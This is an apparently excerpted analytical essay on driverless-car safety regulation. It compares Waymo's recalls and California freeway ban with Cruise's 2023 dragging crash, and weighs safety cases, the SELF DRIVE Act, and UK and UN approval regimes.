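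Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the two November recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Waymo said that the closed-lane fault had caused no reported collisions or injuries and that the company was still developing a remedy, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

A crash rate leaves out almost all of these incidents. It could include the collision with the child in Santa Monica, but when a car drives past a school bus or through a work site without hitting anyone, the crash count stays the same and the added miles slightly lower the rate.

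### Total harm or specific failures

Someone who cares only about total harm can accept all these failures and still want Waymo's cars on the road. By mid-2026 the cars were driving about 4 million miles a week. If humans drove all those miles instead, and the crash rates from 2021 to 2024 still held, there would be roughly 10 more police-reportable crashes each week, about four of which would injure someone. A few weeks of these extra crashes would probably do more harm than all the known failures in the table, which include one child's minor injuries.

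Waymo has reasoned in a similar way. Before it decided on the school bus recall, its safety board reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. In the statement Wilkins quotes, the company said its data confirmed that it was making roads safer by reducing crashes caused by "human impairment, distraction, or error".

The estimate of 10 crashes a week has limits. Some of the 4 million miles in mid-2026 were on freeways, which the IIHS study excluded, and Waymo has expanded well beyond the study's four areas. Some robotaxi trips also don't replace car trips. Even so, anyone who wants to ground the whole fleet has to explain why the extra crashes would be justified.

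Critics of this argument can reply that the absence of collisions proves little. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least 24 times in 2026. If each incursion had a 12% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 24. The evidence is even weaker because seven of the incursions happened on the same day, under similar conditions. A collision could also do much more harm than a typical city crash, because a car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the energy it has at 25 mph, and road workers are on foot.

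Shared software makes the problem larger because when Waymo's software misreads a row of cones, every Waymo car that arrives may repeat the mistake, whereas a person who misreads it makes only one. An update can also introduce a fault into thousands of cars within weeks, as the school bus case showed, and a record from older software would not have revealed that fault.

A safety record from one kind of road may not apply to another. The IIHS result includes no freeway miles, so it can't show how well Waymo's cars drive on freeways. Waymo had other evidence, since it had tested on California freeways for years before carrying the public there, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. But that testing did not prevent the failures at closed lanes.

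Even a record from city streets may not fully apply in another city. Insurers face this problem when a robotaxi company enters a new city and they have to set a price before any claims come in. Jang argues that they can't treat miles in Phoenix and Miami as interchangeable, because pedestrians, junctions and weather differ. Although Waymo's fleet had driven more than 100 million miles, Jang's model of its crashes gave a city's own record only 12% to 46% of the weight in estimating that city's crash rate, and gave the rest to the wider pool.

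A defender of the total harm argument could answer that total harm should include possible future deaths, such as the chance that a car will kill a road worker next month, even if none has done so yet. The defender would be right, but would also be conceding much of the critics' case, because that chance can't be calculated from a crash rate. Someone has to estimate it from tests, near misses and an understanding of how the software works.

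The defender can argue more convincingly that a company required to prove its cars safe in every rare situation would never launch, because engineers can always think of another one. Meanwhile, people would go on dying in ordinary crashes. This is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it doesn't excuse a fault that the company already knows about and can avoid, just as a hospital with a low death rate still has to correct a mislabeled drug.

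On the evidence so far, Waymo's crash rate is a strong reason to let its cars keep driving on the kinds of streets where that rate was recorded, but it gives little support for allowing them on new kinds of road or for assuming they will respond correctly in situations they have seldom met.

### A safety case for the moment after a crash

The dragging on Fifth Street was such a situation. A safety case could have addressed it by claiming that, after a collision, the car does not move until it is certain that no one is underneath.

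The word "can" makes the claim demanding. The wording "until the software detects no person under it" would be much easier to satisfy, and Cruise's car satisfied it while a woman was trapped underneath. To support the stronger version, a company would have to establish several smaller claims. The table lists a simplified set of them and shows how Cruise's design would have done on each.

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Cruise's design in October 2023 |
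|---|---|---|
| The car notices any collision that could put a person under it | Tests with dummies standing, falling and lying down, at many speeds and angles, with a count of missed contacts | Worked on Fifth Street, where the software registered a collision |
| It then stays still, even if the software is wrong about what it hit or where | A review of every rule that lets the car move again, and tests that feed the software a false impact location | Failed, because the software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact and started a pullover |
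| No other goal, such as clearing the lane, can override the stop | Simulations in which the map, the traffic and the lane position all favor moving | Failed, because pulling over took priority and a map error made the car reject the lane it was in |
| Someone or something can establish that the space under the car is empty | Trials with dummies in hidden positions, at night and in rain, using sensors under the car or a person at the scene | Failed, because the car had no such check and never identified the legs that its side camera could see |
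| The car waits for a person with enough information to release it | Drills with remote assistants, measured connection delays, and rules for consulting emergency crews | Failed, because the car asked for help but did not wait for an answer |
| If the car moves anyway, it stops again within inches | Tests with weighted dummies that measure resistance and wheel slip | Failed, because the car went about 20 feet before wheel slip stopped it |

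Under these claims, the car first protects the person by detecting the collision and staying still. It then checks underneath and waits for an informed human before moving again. Stopping within inches is a backup if something else goes wrong, but it can't replace the other steps because even a few inches of movement could do serious harm.

The company would also have to address the objection that staying put can be dangerous, for example on a light-rail track. It should therefore explain in its safety case how staff would halt the trains and get help to the car. If the company believes the car should sometimes move anyway, it has to describe and defend those exceptions. Cruise's engineers had in effect made such an exception for side impacts without having to justify it to a regulator.

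If the car was wrong about where it was hit, it might drive away. A reviewer would only have needed to ask about that case, and Cruise could have found the answer by testing with a dummy on a track or by reading its own software rules.

Admittedly, the claim is easy to write after the crash. A team working in 2022 might have left it out, even though a person under a car is not an unusual hazard, and reviewers can't examine the evidence for a claim that nobody made. A list of hazards like the one in UL 4600 makes such omissions less likely but doesn't rule them out.

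Cruise's crash rate could not have revealed the gap beforehand. By the company's count, none of its cars had injured a pedestrian before October 2, 2023. If the fault led to a dragging once every 5 million miles on average, a fleet would have an 82% chance of driving its first million miles without one and a 37% chance of driving 5 million miles without one.

The crash rate would not have revealed the fault afterward either. The collision on Fifth Street counts as one crash whether the car stays still or drags the woman 20 feet, so two fleets that differed only in this fault would have had the same crash rate. Records of injury severity might eventually have shown a difference, but only after the fault had hurt people.

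Waymo's much longer record has the same weakness. In the 50 million miles that the IIHS researchers studied, five of its police-reportable crashes involved a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Even if its cars responded correctly after all five, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. NHTSA is also examining how the Waymo car in Santa Monica responded after it hit the child, which crash totals don't measure.

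### Why the DMV suspended Cruise but only restricted Waymo

The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023. In November 2026 it left Waymo's permits in force but barred its driverless cars from California's freeways, while still allowing them to carry passengers on surface streets, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, and it has temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets too.

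Waymo appears to have been treated more leniently than Cruise, which lost its permits after a single incident in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The DMV said Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", and a department spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that the latest incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The DMV has not published a comparison of the two decisions, so any explanation of the difference is partly inference.

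The most convincing explanation is that limiting which roads the cars could use would remove the danger from Waymo's fault but not from Cruise's. Waymo's cars can't enter closed freeway lanes if they stay off freeways. Cruise's cars might have dragged someone after a collision on any street they used, so the DMV could have removed that danger only by keeping them off the road or requiring a person in the driver's seat.

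Cruise's failure to disclose the pullover probably mattered as well, because a regulator that doubts what a company tells it can't easily rely on a partial limit. The DMV's published statement about Waymo contains no similar accusation. The department also acted within a week of the Burlingame incident, but took three weeks after the Fifth Street crash, when it at first lacked an accurate account.

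The difference in harm supports the same conclusion. Cruise's car seriously injured a woman, while Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the incidents on U.S. 101. Waymo's long record on surface streets may also have helped, although the DMV did not mention it in its statement.

New rules could be part of the explanation, but probably a small one. According to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026), the DMV approved them on April 28, 2026, and they expanded its enforcement tools. But the DMV could already limit Cruise without stopping its operations, as it did in August 2023 when it told the company to halve its fleet.

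To return to freeways, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operating domain. A lower average crash rate would not meet that condition, because the DMV is asking for evidence about particular hazards, which is closer to part of a safety case.

Restricting self-driving cars on one type of road addresses only faults confined to that type of road. The freeway restriction does not protect children crossing in front of school buses on surface streets, or address the problem with police hand signals at intersections that led to the November recall. People on those streets depend on Waymo's software fixes and NHTSA's checks on whether they worked.

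## Who should check the safety case before cars are deployed

Cruise's engineers programmed its cars to pull over after a side impact, and nobody outside the company had to approve that rule before the cars carried passengers. A safety case would have documented the rule, but that helps only if someone reading it can spot the flaw and has the power to object. A government can leave the checking to the company and step in when something goes wrong, require a written safety case that regulators may ask to see, or keep the cars off the road until an independent body has accepted the safety case.

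### What each kind of check costs

American carmakers have certified their own vehicles for about 60 years. The best argument for extending self-certification to automated driving is that the people who build a system understand it better than any official, and they change it quickly. Cruise made a major software release about every 70,000 driverless miles. An agency that took three months to review each one might have approved software that Cruise had already replaced. Self-certification also keeps trade secrets inside the company and needs few government experts. A company that wrongly certifies a vehicle still faces recalls and lawsuits.

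Self-certification works best when the government has set a standard that anyone can test a car against. A carmaker that certifies its brakes, for example, has to meet a federal limit on stopping distance. No federal standard yet covers how well an automated driving system drives, so a company can certify a driverless car without showing that it will stop for a pedestrian.

If regulators can request a safety case but don't have to approve it, the company still has to produce a dated record of what it believed and why. Engineers have to write down their reasons before launch, and some will notice a weak step as they do so. After a crash, investigators can compare the document with what the car did. The company doesn't have to wait for a reply, so launch is delayed only by the time it takes to prepare the case. The agency needs only enough experts to review the cases it requests, and the company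 discloses trade secrets only when it receives a request. However, regulators may not read a bad argument until someone gets hurt.

The argument for independent approval is that a company with a lot of money at stake has a reason to settle doubtful points in its own favor, even if everyone there is honest. Cruise, for example, stood to receive $1.35 billion from SoftBank for opening its driverless service. An outside reviewer doesn't have that incentive, and may ask about something the engineers never considered. But independent approval is the most expensive check, because it can take months and needs specialists whom the companies would also like to hire. It also exposes the whole design to outsiders, and an official who has accepted a safety case may be slow to admit later that it was wrong.

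The harm from a delay depends on the size of the fleet. If a company wanted to launch 30 cars that would each drive 100 miles a day, a six-month review would keep them from driving about 550,000 miles. If the cars were as much safer than human drivers as Waymo's were in the IIHS study, they would have about 2.6 fewer police-reportable crashes per million miles, so the review would lead to one or two extra crashes. A six-month delay for a fleet that would drive 4 million miles a week would lead to about 270 extra crashes.

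Independent approval is therefore a small burden before a small first launch, but a large one if it applies to every change in a large fleet. A regulator could require approval when a company first removes its safety drivers or moves onto a new kind of road, and require only notice for routine updates. But it would have to define "routine" carefully, because an update that seemed ordinary in August 2025 led Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses.

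### The SELF DRIVE Act

Congress has been considering the middle course. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, which Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced in the U.S. Congress on February 5, 2026, as H.R. 7390, would stop a manufacturer from selling an automated driving system or putting it into interstate commerce without first developing a safety case. The company would have to argue that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury", which is close to California's wording. It would have to include:

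- the hardware and software, including the sensors, brakes, steering and backups;
- the operating domain, and how the system performs each part of the driving task within it;
- the engineering methods, including every hazard analysis;
- an analysis of how safely the system performs, with the criteria that the manufacturer used to accept it;
- how the system anticipates and responds to any potential crash;
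- any lights or messages that warn other road users when the car enters a minimal risk condition;
- how the system meets a list of competencies, such as responding to pedestrians, school buses and emergency crews, obeying traffic law and stopping safely.

The company would choose its own criteria for acceptable performance. Sidley points out that the competencies depend on words like "appropriately" and "sufficient", although the law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective. If NHTSA judged a safety case inadequate and the company disagreed, the agency might struggle to prove that it was right.

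Under the text that Latta introduced, a company would give its safety case to the Secretary of Transportation, acting through NHTSA, on request, and nobody would have to approve it. Smart Cities Dive (2026) described the January draft as requiring companies to submit their safety cases, but the introduced text creates no routine duty to do so. It also gives the public no right to read them. A company without a safety case could face civil penalties.

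By September 30, 2027, the department would have to turn the requirement into a federal safety standard covering "each ADS version" that a manufacturer produces. If it missed the deadline, it would only have to tell Congress why. The bill does not define "version". If every major release counted, Cruise would have needed fourteen safety cases for its first million driverless miles.

For vehicles with automated driving systems, the bill would also replace the Standing General Order with a national repository of crash and mileage data. Companies would have to report crashes that kill someone, send someone to a hospital, set off an airbag, require a tow, or involve hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. This would apply if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The report would be due 30 days after the crash or 10 days after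 the company learned of it, whichever was later. Each quarter for five years, companies would also report how far their cars had traveled with the system engaged. The bill set September 30, 2026, as the deadline for creating the repository, so any version that passes now will need a new date.

The most disputed part would override state law. Once a company had developed a safety case, no state or city could prohibit it, "in whole or in part", from selling its system or introducing it into interstate commerce. States could see the federal crash data but could not demand their own reports of the same crashes. They would still control traffic law, registration, insurance, inspections and congestion, among other things.

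It is unclear what would happen to a permit system like California's. The February text repeats the wording of the January draft's override, which Sidley thinks may leave states free to regulate cars already in use, for example by revoking an operating license. On that reading, the DMV could still have suspended Cruise after the crash, but might not have been able to demand proof of safety before the cars went on the road. That would weaken the check when the fleet is small and checking is least burdensome.

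### Objections and replies

Michael Brooks (2026), who runs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told a House subcommittee in January that companies would "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in" their safety cases. "Never" is too strong, since NHTSA could demand one at any time. But the agency would have to know which safety case to ask for, and it usually learns that from a crash or a complaint.

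Brooks also objected that the bill would override state law before a federal performance standard existed to replace it. The federal government normally displaces a state rule by writing its own, but under the bill a company's private document would be enough. Brooks wants mandatory standards, independent review, and reporting of near misses and other incidents that don't involve a crash. The repository would not collect those incidents, so it would not have recorded most of Waymo's failures around school buses and closed freeway lanes.

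Some of his other objections concern the January draft, and the February text addresses them at least in part. He feared that states would lose their powers over traffic law, insurance, registration, car dealers, inspections and congestion. The February text protects all of these, but it does not list licensing or crash investigation, which he also named. He also worried that injured people would be unable to sue. Under the February text, complying with the federal requirements does not exempt anyone from liability at common law. But existing vehicle safety law has a nearly identical sentence, and in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court still blocked a lawsuit that conflicted with a federal airbag rule. A company might try the same defense.

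Brooks's complaint about compulsory arbitration still applies, because the bill does not ban robotaxi companies from requiring it in their terms of service. Such a requirement would affect passengers more than people like the woman on Fifth Street, who had signed nothing. Brooks also objects that the bill leaves out Level 2 driver assistance, which he says has been implicated in far more deaths and injuries than higher levels of automation.

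Industry groups mostly argue that a single national rule would get safer cars onto the road sooner. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) counted 34 states with their own laws on self-driving and warned that China was ahead on measures such as miles driven and vehicles in operation. It also cited a Chamber study estimating that widespread use of self-driving cars could prevent 12,000 deaths a year. Jeff Farrah, who heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, said the bill would provide "clear rules, strong safety standards, and the regulatory certainty needed" to expand nationwide, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*.

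The argument for uniformity is strong for the vehicle itself, since a company can't sensibly build 34 versions of a braking system. It is weaker for permission to drive in a particular place, because evidence from wide streets in Phoenix may not transfer to San Francisco. The estimate of 12,000 lives also doesn't settle who should do the checking, because it assumes the cars are safe, which is what the check is meant to test. Consumer Reports (2026) made a similar point to the Senate, asking for a framework built on "rigorously evaluated safety data" instead of an assumption that all such cars are safer than human drivers.

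### The 12–11 vote and the bill's position now

On February 10, 2026, the House subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade sent the bill to the full Energy and Commerce Committee by 12 votes to 11. All the Democrats voted no, including Debbie Dingell of Michigan, who had written the draft with Latta and then withdrew her sponsorship. Smart Cities Dive reported that the opposition came from concern about state powers and weak data reporting. Dingell still expected the parties to agree eventually.

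They had not done so by June, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). In May another House committee had approved a $580 billion highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, by 62 votes to 2. The bill left out the SELF DRIVE Act but would require makers of driverless trucks to show, in a safety case, that the trucks perform at least as safely as human-driven vehicles. That is a more definite test than "unreasonable risk". The vote suggests that both parties can accept a safety case written by the manufacturer, although most members were probably voting mainly on roads and bridges.

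The SELF DRIVE Act appears not to have advanced since the subcommittee voted on it in February. The Lobby News' spring timeline, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), lists no later action. Over the summer, the Eno Center for Transportation judged in its *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* that a federal framework for passenger cars was unlikely to pass in this Congress. In October, Aued (2026), in *Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot*, still described cities and states as filling the gap.

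Democrats won the House in November and will take control in January 2027. Rick Larsen, who will probably chair the committee behind the highway bill, said he would not start that bill from scratch (Wilson 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). That helps the truck provisions more than H.R. 7390, which belongs to a different committee. If H.R. 7390 does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, someone will have to reintroduce it. The new version will need support from Democrats, who all voted against this one.

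NHTSA is working on a standard for how self-driving cars drive. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, wants to identify "behavioral competencies" and tests for them, so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. He hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In September the agency was still preparing an early notice to ask for comments, Fischer (2026) wrote in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*. Such a standard would make self-certification much stronger, because companies would have something to certify against. But tests can include only situations someone thought of, and they would need to cover what a car does after it hits a person.

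Federal officials already approve some driverless cars before launch. According to *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026), NHTSA allowed Zoox on July 30, 2026 to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years under special oversight. Zoox needed permission because its vehicles lack standard equipment such as a steering wheel. A company that puts equally untested software in an ordinary car, as Cruise did with the Bolt, doesn't need federal approval. Whether a company needs that approval therefore depends more on the car's controls than on how well it drives.

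### California, the United Kingdom and the United Nations

In the United States, California has moved furthest toward prior approval. Its April 2026 rules require a safety case from the company, and the DMV decides whether to grant a permit. The DMV is independent of the company, but it has no numerical threshold to apply, so the quality of its check depends heavily on its staff. The rules are in force, although the Teamsters union sued the DMV during the summer. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, the union alleges that the department did not properly analyze the economic and human costs of allowing driverless trucks.

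The United Kingdom chose prior approval in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A company will need government authorization for a self-driving car, and the car's operator will need a license if nobody aboard is responsible for the driving. The government must set safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver. The Act leaves the contents of an application to later regulations, but the law commissions whose report led to the Act had recommended that companies submit a safety case for the authorities to assess. The government plans to introduce the full system in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before then.

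The United Nations forum that coordinates vehicle rules has drafted a global regulation on automated driving. The draft calls for a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, physical tests and reports from cars in service. In Europe and Japan, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, that authority would judge the safety case. The United States belongs to a separate UN agreement that lets each country write a global rule into its own law and keep its own way of enforcing it. An American company could therefore still judge its own safety case.

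The forum planned to vote on the regulation in June 2026. In September, Kara Fischer, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, included shaping "the 2026 global technical regulation" in a list of NHTSA's continuing tasks. The Department of Transportation also wants other countries to recognize American self-certification. The regulation won't bind a company operating only in the United States until NHTSA writes it into federal rules.

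### How Cruise would have fared

The table applies each system to Cruise as it was in 2022 and 2023. The British and UN entries assume their rules were fully in force, and all entries except those in the first row are estimates.

| System | The pullover after the crash | Driverless mileage in San Francisco | The incomplete crash reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rules in 2023 | NHTSA acted only after the dragging | No federal rule required it | Cruise corrected its account after a month |
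| SELF DRIVE Act | Cruise would have had to explain its crash response, but perhaps to nobody outside | NHTSA would have had quarterly totals, but not necessarily for one city | Cruise would have owed no report until November 1 |
| California's 2026 rules | A DMV reviewer could have found the flaw before issuing a permit | The DMV would need test and paid mileage together | The DMV would still need evidence to check the company's account |
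| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Officials could have refused authorization | Officials could have demanded the data | Inspectors could have gathered their own evidence |
| UN draft regulation | An authority could have found the flaw, but not in a country with self-certification | Reports from cars in service might have included it | Officials would still need evidence to check the company's account |

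A reviewer had the best chance of finding the pullover fault before launch, and would only have had to ask what the car does if it is wrong about where it was hit. Under the SELF DRIVE Act, Cruise would have had to explain how its system responded to crashes, and one of its own engineers might have asked that question while writing the explanation. But the bill also requires that the car be able to reach a minimal risk condition safely, and Cruise could have offered the pullover as proof of this.

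The British standard of a careful and competent driver would have helped a reviewer see the problem, because a car that drove on after a collision without checking plainly fell short of it. Prior approval would have given officials another chance to find Cruise's mistake. But they would have had to test or discuss that situation, and a reviewer with thousands of pages to read might never have reached it.

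The lack of mileage data is easier to fix, though the SELF DRIVE Act would have fixed only part of it. A national total that mixed driverless miles in San Francisco with supervised miles in Phoenix and Austin would have made Cruise's crash rate look too low. California's figures were local, but each of its two agencies held only some of them. Anyone who wants a usable crash rate has to ask for miles and crashes with the same boundaries and dates.

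Cruise wrote the incomplete reports after the crash, so no check before launch could have caught them. NHTSA could have caught the first one as soon as it arrived, because Cruise had sent the agency the full video about an hour earlier. An official who compared the two would have seen that the report was incomplete. A rule requiring companies to file all the video with the written report, and officials to compare them, would have done more here than any safety case.

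The SELF DRIVE Act would have made this problem worse. Cruise knew about the crash immediately, so its report would have been due 30 days later, on November 1, eight days after California suspended its permits on October 24. Brooks's complaint that the bill would weaken crash reporting is justified on this point. British law would have put more pressure on Cruise, because it makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the authorities and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents themselves. American prosecutors also charged Cruise with a crime, but more than a year after the crash.

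### What a buyer or investor could ask for

A buyer can refuse to pay until it has seen the evidence for the safety case, without waiting for a government to choose a system for checking it. A confidentiality agreement can protect the company's trade secrets. By Vogt's account, SoftBank's second payment depended on the start of driverless operation. An investor could instead pay only after an outside engineer, whom the company did not choose, accepts the safety case. The investor may also want the cars deployed quickly, so the engineer's fee should be the same whether or not they accept it.

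The following requests are inferences from what went wrong at Cruise, not an established standard. A company could satisfy all of them and still have a serious crash.

- Ask for the safety case with its known gaps. The company should list the hazards it has not resolved, the assumptions it has not tested and any objections from its own engineers. Some Cruise employees thought the cars were not ready in early 2022, and an investor would have wanted to hear their reasons. A safety case that admits no gaps probably hasn't had a critical reader.
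- Ask for mileage and crashes by road type, city and software version, with driverless miles separate from supervised ones. The buyer should get every collision, including those that the company leaves out of its published comparisons. Cruise excluded 13 of the 36 collisions in its first million driverless miles, which a buyer could have checked one by one.
- Watch an incident-response drill that the staff do not expect. Put a dummy under a car at night, and time how long the remote team takes to notice it, call 911 and keep the car still. Representative Kevin Mullin's bill on emergency response, which Fischer describes in her July article, would require companies to answer a hotline within 30 seconds, a useful target. The drill should continue until someone has written the report to the regulator, so that the buyer can compare it with the video.
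- Find out who can stop the fleet. That person should be able to do it without the chief executive's consent and should not earn a bonus for launching on time. At Cruise, Vogt and his chief operating officer made that decision the day after the crash, while the next chief safety officer had a veto over the return to the road. A buyer should ask when the person with this power last used it, and what happened to them afterward.
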